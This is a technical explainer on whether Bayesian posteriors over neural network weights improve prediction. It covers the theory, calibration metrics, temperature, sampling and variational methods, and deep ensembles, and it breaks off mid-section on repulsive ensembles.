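# Do Bayesian posteriors over neural network weights improve prediction at scale?

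## What is a posterior over weights, and why should it predict better?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one list that fits the training data, and the network uses that list for all later predictions. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over possible lists, called the posterior, and averages their predictions, giving more weight to lists that explain the data well. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach for small networks in the 1990s. It is attractive today because large networks are often overconfident, and a single list gives no information about other lists that fit the same data but predict differently.

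Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) wrote in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that, as of early that year, they knew of no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks. In the two networks they tested, the posterior given by Bayes' rule predicted worse than ordinary training. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (November 2026) were still comparing priors and inference methods to find out where such failures come from, in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. The 2020 result surprised people because there is a short proof that averaging predictions over the posterior should improve them. The proof has conditions, and most of the later dispute is about which of them fails.

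### The weight posterior and the average over it

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for a training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. A Bayesian model needs two ingredients. The likelihood $p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels actually observed. In a classifier, $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the softmax output: the network computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, by default an independent Gaussian for each weight with mean zero and a shared variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

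$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator only makes the total equal one. Taking minus the logarithm of the rest, with the Gaussian prior, gives

$$U(w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const.}$$

The sum is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the squared term is weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. The weights that minimise $U$ have the highest posterior density and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Deterministic training with weight decay approximately finds them, so Cheng and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent with weight decay as their non-Bayesian baseline.

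Where deterministic training plugs one setting into the network, the Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. This average is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, so practitioners draw $S$ weight settings, more or less accurately, from the posterior and average their output probabilities, not the weights themselves. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that deterministic training fits the same formula, with a point mass at the MAP estimate in place of the posterior.

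In a toy example, suppose only two weight settings are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For some new input, the first setting gives class A a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.30. The MAP prediction uses only the more probable setting, so it is 0.95. The posterior predictive averages the two, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. Both predictions favor class A, but if the true class is B, the MAP prediction gave it a probability of only 0.05, while the posterior predictive gave it 0.31. The loss, defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is then 3.00 for MAP and 1.17 for the posterior predictive. If the true class is A, MAP has the lower loss, 0.05 against 0.37.

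The example also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The disagreement between 0.95 and 0.30 is epistemic, because more training data would favour one setting over the other and so resolve it. The lighter setting's own 30/70 split is aleatoric. If that setting is the true one, the label is random with those probabilities, and more data would not reduce that randomness.

Averaging therefore matters only where plausible weight settings disagree, and that disagreement can vanish with enough data. In the regression example of *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017), the posterior concentrates around a single estimate as the training set grows, and the Bayesian prediction approaches the ordinary one. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks are far from this limit because they have so many weights that very different solutions remain plausible given the data. The possible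 gain from averaging at large scale depends partly on whether that stays true as training sets grow along with the networks.

### Why the average should win

Suppose the true weights $w^*$ really do come from the prior $p(w)$, and the labels in $D$ really do come from the network with those weights. A forecaster sees $D$ and a new input $x$, and must announce a probability distribution $q$ for the new label $y$. Given $D$, the distribution of $w^*$ is exactly the weight posterior, so the distribution of $y$ is exactly the posterior predictive. Call it $p$ for short. The forecaster's expected log loss is then

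$$-\sum_y p(y) \log q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which does not depend on $q$. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. So the best announcement is the posterior predictive. This holds for every data set, and therefore on average over data sets.

According to *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007), the statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that, for a given prior, the Bayesian prediction has a lower expected divergence than any rule that plugs in a single estimate. Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, state the result for any predictive rule, whether or not it uses a single estimate.

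In the toy case, class A has probability 0.69 by assumption, so the expected loss is 0.62 for the average and 0.96 for the MAP answer. The difference of 0.34 combines two cases. If the heavier setting is true, which has probability 0.6, the MAP answer's expected loss is 0.21 lower than the average's. If the lighter one is true, it is 1.18 higher. The theorem applies to the net result over many draws from the prior and does not guarantee that averaging does better for any one true $w^*$.

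The proof uses three premises, and the promise can fail at each.

- **The right prior.** Weights drawn from $p(w)$ must resemble the weights that generate real data. A Gaussian over millions of weights is a choice of convenience. Bolik and Hofmann note that choosing a meaningful prior is hard for anything more complex than a location parameter, and a network is a good deal more complex than that.
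- **The right likelihood.** Some setting of this network must produce the true label probabilities, noise included. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is correct and that we merely do not know which. If the truth is a mixture of hypotheses, Wilson and Izmailov warn, the average may appear to get worse with more data, because the posterior collapses onto one of them.
- **Exact inference.** The average must use the true posterior. Every practical method uses a stand-in.

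Wenzel and colleagues give the same three possible causes for the failures they report: the inference, the prior or the likelihood. They also tested a case in which the first two premises hold by construction, fitting small networks to synthetic data sampled from the prior. The unmodified Bayesian posterior gave the best predictions, as the theorem implies. The theory is therefore not in doubt, but photographs and film reviews may not satisfy its premises.

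Pitas and Arbel give a different diagnosis in *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023). They argue that Bayesian inference does not readily give high-probability guarantees about performance on new data, and that researchers who grade Bayesian models on held-out test sets expect something the theory never provided. The dispute is partly about what to expect from Bayesian inference, because a result that holds on average over problems drawn from the prior is weaker than a bound on the error for the actual problem.

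### A weaker argument that often gets mistaken for it

There is another reason why averages do well, and it has nothing to do with Bayes' rule. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality applies: for any weights $\pi_i$ that add up to one,

$$-\log \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i(y) \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i \left(-\log p_i(y)\right)$$

The loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the individual networks' losses. This holds even for randomly chosen networks, so it doesn't require a prior, a likelihood or a posterior.

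But Jensen's inequality compares the combined prediction's loss only with the average loss of its members. In the toy case with B as the truth, the two settings have losses of 3.00 and 0.36, with a weighted average of 1.94. The combined prediction's loss of 1.17 is lower than that average but still much higher than the better setting's. Similarly, if every sample from a weight posterior predicts rather poorly, while deterministic training finds one setting that predicts well, averaging the samples improves on them, but the single network still predicts better. So an experiment in which ten posterior samples together beat the same samples one at a time is very little evidence for the Bayesian claim. The comparison has to be with a well-trained network obtained independently of the posterior.

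### How to keep score

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is the true one. Averaging changes accuracy only when it changes which class is most probable, and in the toy case it did not. If the two settings had given class A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, the average would have been 0.46 and the prediction would have changed to B.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the loss used above, averaged over the test set. It is the fairest test of the theory because the optimality proof uses the same loss. The loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct answer approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score.

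The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less heavily than NLL does. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the true class is B, the toy average scores 0.69² + 0.69² = 0.95 and the MAP answer scores 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.81, where 2 is the worst possible score. Some papers report the square root of the Brier score. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score on either by reporting the true probabilities.

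Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether stated confidence matches the hit rate. One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions. Take 100 predictions:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
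| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.65 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and both gaps add to the ECE.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero. With ten equally common classes, its confidence and accuracy are both 10%. To avoid relying on ECE alone, Minderer and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), also report NLL, the Brier score and reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence over the whole range. A claim that Bayesian averaging improves calibration deserves little weight if accuracy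 or NLL also got worse.

### What a weight posterior has to beat

The obvious opponent is one network, trained deterministically with properly tuned settings. It costs one training run and one pass per prediction.

A stronger baseline takes almost no extra computation. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found that newer networks had become less well calibrated even as their error rates fell, and that a very simple fix called temperature scaling often worked best. It divides all the logits by one positive constant, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax. This constant is fitted on validation data after training, without changing the weights. Networks are commonly overconfident, so the fitted $\tau$ is typically above 1, which makes the probabilities less extreme, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*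 (2024). With $\tau = 2$, the toy network's 0.95 becomes 0.81. Accuracy stays the same because the scaling preserves the order of the classes.

Rescaling and averaging can give the same number on one input and different numbers on the next. In the toy case, a $\tau$ of about 3.7 turns 0.95 into 0.69, which matches the posterior predictive. On a second input where both weight settings give class A 0.95, the average stays at 0.95 because the two settings agree, while the rescaled network drops to 0.69 again because it uses the same $\tau$ for every input. If weight posteriors can improve calibration in a way that rescaling can't, it is by telling these two inputs apart.

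Researchers disagree about whether to rescale the deterministic network before comparing. According to Arbel and colleagues, some treat the rescaled network as a new model, while others make rescaling part of the evaluation. In their example, a Bayesian network based on a Gaussian fitted around one trained solution is clearly better calibrated than its deterministic counterpart, but only marginally better once the metric includes recalibration. A comparison without the rescaled baseline may therefore attribute to Bayes' rule a gain that tuning a single constant would have produced.

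The deep ensemble is the strongest of the usual baselines. It trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions with equal weight, so five members require five training runs. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this is a version of Bayesian inference. In their view, the members are several high points of the same posterior, and because they lie far apart, they disagree more usefully than many samples from around a single point. Wenzel and colleagues count ensembles as non-Bayesian. Either way, an ensemble needs no explicit posterior, so if a carefully constructed posterior only matches an ensemble that uses the same compute, the gain comes from averaging, and Jensen's inequality may be enough to explain it.

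### Three things called temperature

The softmax temperature $\tau$ acts on a network's outputs. The posterior temperature $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, and it comes in two versions:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\right]^{1/T} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{tempered}}(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)$$

At $T = 1$, the cold and tempered posteriors both equal the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Below 1, a cold posterior sharpens the likelihood and prior together, while a tempered posterior sharpens only the likelihood. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, giving a warm posterior. Setting $T = 0.5$ has the same effect on the likelihood as counting every training example twice. As $T$ goes to zero, the cold posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate, so lowering $T$ from 1 toward 0 moves from the full Bayesian average to something close to ordinary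 training.

In the toy case, cooling to $T = 0.5$ squares the masses 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. The predicted probability of class A rises from 0.69 to 0.75, part of the way to the MAP answer. If the premises of the theorem hold, cooling cannot reduce the expected loss, though here it raises it by less than 0.01.

Tempering can also move mass away from the heavier setting. Suppose the prior gave that setting 0.8 and the lighter one 0.2, and the data favoured the lighter one, bringing the posterior to 0.6 and 0.4. Doubling the weight of the data but not the prior changes the masses to 0.36 and 0.64, and the predicted probability of class A falls to 0.53.

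With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is equivalent to a tempered posterior with a narrower prior, as *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) explains. This is because raising a Gaussian to the power $1/T$ gives another Gaussian with its variance multiplied by $T$. At $T = 0.01$, for example, cooling with a prior standard deviation of 1 is the same as tempering with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Researchers who tune both the prior variance and $T$ therefore search the same family of posteriors with either version. If they fix the variance, the two families differ, and results at the same $T$ may differ too.

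Terminology varies between papers, so one has to check the formula in each. Arbel and colleagues use "tempered" for the version that scales both the likelihood and the prior, while Wilson and Izmailov call the likelihood-only version "cold" whenever $T$ is below 1. Wenzel and colleagues introduced the name "cold posterior effect" for their finding that held-out predictions are best at some $T$ below 1. Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), attribute the effect largely to data augmentation.

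The best $T$ is often below 1, which sharpens the posterior, while the best $\tau$ is usually above 1, which softens a network's predictions. These results are consistent because $T$ controls how widely the networks in the average may differ from each other, and $\tau$ corrects the confidence of one network.

Putting the softmax temperature inside the likelihood does not give a tempered posterior either. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises each class probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to one. Tempering omits the rescaling. Kapoor and colleagues show in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) that rescaling limits how sharp the likelihood of a single observation can become at any temperature, while tempering can sharpen it without limit. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier with the rescaled likelihood,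 the cold posterior effect remained.

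## How is the posterior approximated in practice?

The toy posterior of the previous section had two weight settings, so we could average over it in one line of arithmetic. A real network has infinitely many settings in a space with millions of dimensions. Even a grid with only two values per weight has about $10^{30}$ points for a network of 100 weights. The constant $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule is an integral over the same space, so nobody can compute that either. But a computer can quickly evaluate $U(w)$, the negative log posterior up to a constant, and its gradient, or at least estimate them from part of the data. Ordinary training already uses this gradient, and practical methods use both quantities to approximate the posterior.

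The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes, and a large share of them are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100!, or about $10^{158}$, ways. With ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged.

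*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) expresses the posterior as a mixture in which all copies of a network with reordered neurons are equally probable. Rescaled copies are not equally probable, because the Gaussian prior favours small weights. Weight decay also favours small weights, but the 392-weight image classifiers trained with it in the paper never reached the smallest weights that would compute the same function.

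Copies of a mode that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, so a method that covers one copy well gets the same average prediction as a method that covers them all. The difficulty is finding the modes that compute different functions and weighting them correctly. Symmetry also makes the distance between two weight settings a poor measure of how much their predictions differ, since settings that predict exactly the same thing may lie far apart.

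### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a sequence of weight settings, using a random rule to produce each one from the one before. The rule ensures that, in the long run, the share of settings in any region matches that region's posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of this method whose rule comes from physics. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2012) traces HMC to a 1987 paper by Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth and reports that its first statistical application was to neural networks.

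HMC treats $w$ as the position of a particle and $U(w)$ as the height of the ground, so weights that fit well lie in valleys. It adds a momentum vector $v$ with one entry per weight and defines the total energy $H(w, v) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2$. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw a new $v$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\epsilon$. Each consists of a half-step for the momentum, a full step for the position and another half-step for the momentum:

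$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \epsilon v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

3. Accept the final position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise, record the old position again.

A single weight with $U(w) = w^2/2$ starts at $w = 1$ with momentum $v = 0.5$, and the step size is $\epsilon = 0.2$. The momentum falls to 0.4, the weight moves to 1.08, and the momentum falls again to 0.292. The energy rises from 0.6250 to 0.6258, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.999.

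Exact motion would conserve the energy, and HMC would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps introduce an error of order $\epsilon^2$, which the accept step corrects. *LazyHMC* (2026) explains that this integrator is chosen because it is reversible and preserves volume, so the acceptance formula needs no extra factor. *Delayed rejection Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for sampling multiscale distributions* (2021) points out that step 1 must draw fresh momentum, because otherwise the exact motion would stay at one energy level and sample the wrong distribution.

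HMC can represent any posterior shape, with all its correlations, and its error vanishes as the chain grows longer, but this takes a long time. Energy errors add up over the weights, so larger networks need a smaller step size $\epsilon$ to keep the acceptance rate up. If a million independent weights each have a standard Gaussian posterior, a direct calculation for a single leapfrog step gives an acceptance rate of about 32% with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and less than one in a trillion with $\epsilon = 0.4$.

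Each leapfrog step also needs the gradient over the entire training set, and a chain must climb out of one valley in the loss to reach the next. The largest HMC experiment on a neural network is by Izmailov and colleagues (2021). *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of its chains needed more than 60 million passes through the data on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Even so, other researchers later questioned whether the chains had explored the whole posterior. HMC is therefore an imperfect reference, though still the best available for small networks.

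### Samplers that use minibatches

Stochastic-gradient samplers replace the full gradient with an estimate from a minibatch of $B$ training examples:

$$\hat g(w) = -\frac{n}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{w}{\sigma^2}$$

The simplest of them is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. It takes an ordinary SGD step of size $h$ and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$:

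$$w \leftarrow w - h\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{2hT}\, \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

At $T = 1$ and with very small steps, the chain samples the Bayesian posterior. Cooling the posterior in this sampler means reducing the added noise. At $T = 0$ there is no added noise, and the update rule is plain SGD.

Minibatch gradients also add noise. If one entry of $\hat g$ has variance $V$, the minibatch adds $h^2 V$ to the variance of that weight's update, while the injected noise adds $2hT$. The injected noise dominates when $h$ is tiny, but people use larger steps in practice. With $V = 1000$, $h = 0.001$ and $T = 1$, the two contributions are 0.001 and 0.002, so the chain behaves roughly as if $T$ were 1.5 for that weight. A sampler set to follow Bayes' rule may therefore sample from something closer to a warm posterior.

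Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) keeps HMC's momentum and adds friction $\gamma$, which removes the energy that the noise puts in:

$$v \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\, v - h\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{2h\gamma}\, \xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h v$$

In their usual form, SGLD and SGHMC both skip the accept step. An exact version would have to evaluate $U$ on the full training set, which minibatches are meant to avoid. In high dimensions it would also reject nearly every proposal unless the steps were tiny. Skipping the accept step introduces a bias that remains however long the chain runs.

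Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, trace this bias to the finite step size $h$ and to minibatch noise. A good integrator with full gradients has a bias of order $h^2$, but drawing minibatches independently makes it order $h$, so halving the step halves the bias instead of quartering it. They restore order $h^2$ by going through the minibatches in a random order and then in reverse, which cancels the leading errors. The proof assumes that $U$ is convex. A network's $U$ is not, and they use the method to explore the region around one mode at a time.

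Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that the missing accept step matters little when the step size is small enough, because a poor starting point and too few samples then cause larger errors. This is plausible, but hard to check at the network sizes where it matters, because nobody has exact samples from those posteriors for comparison.

With small steps, a chain also rarely leaves the valley where it started. Cyclical samplers address this by starting each cycle with large steps, which can carry the chain to a new valley, and then shrinking them. They record weights only near the end of the cycle, when the steps are small. One chain can cover several valleys this way, but the large steps follow the posterior poorly, so the share of cycles that end in a given valley depends on the step-size schedule as well as on the valley's posterior mass. Sommer and Rügamer prefer to run many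 chains in parallel from separately trained networks, because successive states of a single chain are strongly correlated in high dimensions.

### Microcanonical Langevin sampling

A newer sampler has no friction and no changes of speed. The chain moves through weight space at a constant pace, and only its direction changes. With $u$ for the direction, a vector of length one, and $d$ for the number of weights, the motion is

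$$dw = u\, dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(-\frac{\nabla U(w)}{d-1}\, dt + \eta\, dW\right)$$

Here $dW$ stands for random kicks of strength $\eta$. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of each push that points along $u$, so the push turns $u$ without changing its length. The sampler is called "microcanonical" after the physics term for a system at fixed energy. Its energy function is chosen so that motion at one fixed energy visits weights in proportion to the posterior.

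The kicks can have any strength without changing that long-run distribution. This is useful because SGLD works only if the minibatch noise is small compared with the injected noise. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the injected kicks with minibatch noise in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*

Their first version failed because minibatch noise is harmless only if it is equally strong in every direction, and it is much stronger for some weights than for others. Sommer and colleagues proved that such uneven noise pulls the chain away from the posterior. They correct for it with a form of preconditioning, keeping a running mean and standard deviation of each weight's gradient and rescaling the weights to make the noise roughly even.

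The test distributions were ten-dimensional and had known answers. On a Gaussian with very unequal widths, and noise that differed between coordinates, rescaling cut the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. Results were less consistent when the noise was correlated across coordinates, which a separate factor for each weight cannot fully undo. With rescaling, the squared bias was still low on the same Gaussian, at 0.055, but on a curved target it was 0.070, hardly better than SGLD's 0.074.

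The chains also diverged in large networks. Since the ideal motion conserves energy, any change in energy during a step measures the numerical error. The final sampler, pSMILE, keeps a running estimate of the 98th percentile of these errors. If a step's error exceeds it, the sampler returns to the previous position and sets the momentum to zero. This resembles HMC's accept step but does not make the sampler exact, because it uses a fixed cutoff instead of the acceptance probability. pSMILE can capture correlations and irregular shapes around a mode, but the cutoff, the step size and the separate rescaling of each weight all introduce error.

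### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The mean-field version gives each weight its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, independent of all the others. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p(w)) = \log p(D) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D))$$

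Both terms in the left-hand expression, the fit to the data and the distance from the prior, can be computed or estimated. Maximising the ELBO works because $\log p(D)$ in the right-hand expression does not depend on $q$, so a higher ELBO means a smaller divergence from the posterior. Multiplying the distance from the prior by $T$ makes the tempered posterior the target instead.

The expectation is awkward because the distribution under it changes during training. The reparameterisation trick gets around this by writing $w_j = \mu_j + s_j \varepsilon_j$, with $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian. The randomness now sits in $\varepsilon$, which has no adjustable parameters, and ordinary backpropagation gives the gradients for $\mu$ and $s$. Bayes by Backprop, the standard algorithm, repeats the following for each minibatch. It draws $\varepsilon$, builds $w$, and computes the gradient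 $g$ of the data loss at $w$, scaled up to the full training set. It then takes a descent step along

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_j}: \; g_j + \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}: \; g_j \varepsilon_j + \frac{s_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{s_j}$$

The term $-1/s_j$ keeps the widths from shrinking to zero, where the method would become deterministic training.

A mean-field Gaussian describes only one mode of the posterior and ignores correlations between weights. Suppose two weights have a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 each and correlation 0.9. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. Under this fit, the sum and the difference of the weights both have variance 0.38, but the true variances are 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. Whether the method underestimates or overestimates the uncertainty of a prediction therefore depends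 on which combination of weights the prediction uses. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Odgers and colleagues that mean-field methods can overestimate predictive variance.

Bayes by Backprop did not keep up as networks grew. It doubles the number of trainable parameters, and the random draw of $w$ makes the gradients noisier. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, answer this with Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), an optimiser that fits the same family of Gaussians by steps much like those of Adam. In each step it draws $w$ from the current Gaussian and computes the minibatch gradient $g$ of the average loss per example. For each weight it then updates

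$$c = g\, \frac{w - \mu}{s^2}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\, \frac{\bar g + \delta \mu}{\bar c + \delta}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(\bar c + \delta)}}$$

The bars denote running averages, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which plays the role of the prior. The quantity $c$ estimates the curvature of the loss. If the gradient rises in proportion to the distance from $\mu$, then multiplying the gradient by that distance and dividing by $s^2$ gives, on average, the rate at which it rises. A single estimate can be negative, so IVON adds a correction to the running average that keeps the average positive.

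Adam divides its step by the square root of the average squared gradient, whereas IVON divides by the curvature, which also sets the width of the posterior. For example, with 50,000 training examples and $\bar c + \delta = 0.02$, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.032. IVON takes about as much compute per step as Adam and is far easier to run at scale than Bayes by Backprop, but its Gaussian still has one mode and no correlations between weights.

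### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. At the MAP estimate the gradient of $U$ is zero, so a Taylor expansion leaves only a curvature term:

$$U(w) \approx U(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\, (w - w_{\text{MAP}})$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $U$, and no longer the HMC energy. Exponentiating $-U$ gives a Gaussian centred on $w_{\text{MAP}}$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. The posterior is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat.

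For a network with 11 million weights, $H$ has about $10^{14}$ entries, so practitioners simplify it. A diagonal version keeps one number per weight and drops all correlations. In the example with two correlated weights, it gives the same variance of 0.19 as the mean-field fit. A Kronecker-factored version treats layers as independent but approximates the correlations within each layer. It writes the layer's block of $H$ as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two million numbers instead of a trillion. Jordahn and colleagues use a last-layer version, which keeps every earlier layer fixed at its trained values.

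Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so the true Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions, which no Gaussian can have. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the network's own second derivatives and never gives negative curvature to the loss. It is exactly the curvature of a network that depends linearly on its weights. For consistency, the linearised Laplace method also predicts with such a network:

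$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_{\text{MAP}}}(x) + J(x)\,(w - w_{\text{MAP}})$$

Under this approximation, the logits for input $x$ have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^\top$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This covariance is large when the output depends strongly on weights that the training data constrain only weakly. The mean logits are still those of the trained network, so the method mostly changes confidence and seldom changes the predicted class.

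The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior using the curvature at a single point. If the loss is flat near that point but rises steeply farther out, the Gaussian extends well into the region of high loss, where the weights fit the data badly. The approximation also leaves out every other mode.

Two methods that need less compute also approximate the posterior around one trained solution. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units at prediction time, as many networks do during training, and averages the predictions from several passes. Its approximate posterior is a set of point masses, one for each pattern of missing units. With a fixed dropout rate, the variety of patterns does not shrink as data accumulate, although a real posterior would narrow. Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) continues SGD at a constant learning rate after training and records the weights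 once per epoch. It then fits a Gaussian to these snapshots, using a covariance with a diagonal part and a low-rank part that captures some correlations. The learning rate influences how far the snapshots spread, and Jordahn and colleagues chose it by validation score, so the width of such a posterior depends partly on tuning and not only on Bayes' rule.

### In what sense a deep ensemble is Bayesian

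All these Gaussian methods describe a single mode. A deep ensemble does the reverse: it covers several modes and gives none of them any width. Written as a distribution over weights, an ensemble of $K$ networks is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta(w - w_k)$$

where $\delta$ is a point mass and each $w_k$ is approximately a local MAP estimate. Averaging over this $q$ gives exactly the ensemble's prediction, and in that sense Wilson and Izmailov's Bayesian reading of ensembles holds.

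But the members of a deep ensemble are not samples from the posterior. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) proved that, under idealised training, the chance that a member ends in a given minimum is the chance that its random start lies in the region from which training leads there. The posterior mass of a valley depends on its depth and width. For example, if two valleys in one dimension have the same depth and shape, but one is three times as wide, their posterior masses are 0.25 and 0.75. If half of all random starts lead to each, an ensemble gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and adding more members does not correct this. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

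Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by changing the prior. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data, here by choosing the one under which the observed labels are most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best choice puts all its mass on weights that maximise the likelihood. Those weights all fit the data equally well, so the posterior is the same set of point masses as the prior. An ensemble of maximum-likelihood networks then averages over its posterior exactly.

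The theorem is correct, but it cannot explain why ensembles predict better than a single network. Any distribution over the best-fitting weights satisfies it, including a point mass on one network, so by this standard a single deterministic network that maximises the likelihood is just as Bayesian as an ensemble. The optimality proof from the previous section does not apply either, because it needs a prior that does not depend on the training labels.

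*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that ensemble members are samples from the posterior in linear models, but not in standard neural networks. Randomised-prior ensembles try to extend this by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. According to *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022), the argument for these ensembles typically relies on a linear likelihood, which is impractical for deep models and classification.

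### Repulsion and warm starts

Independent training does nothing to stop two members from finding the same solution. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and add a term that pushes them apart:

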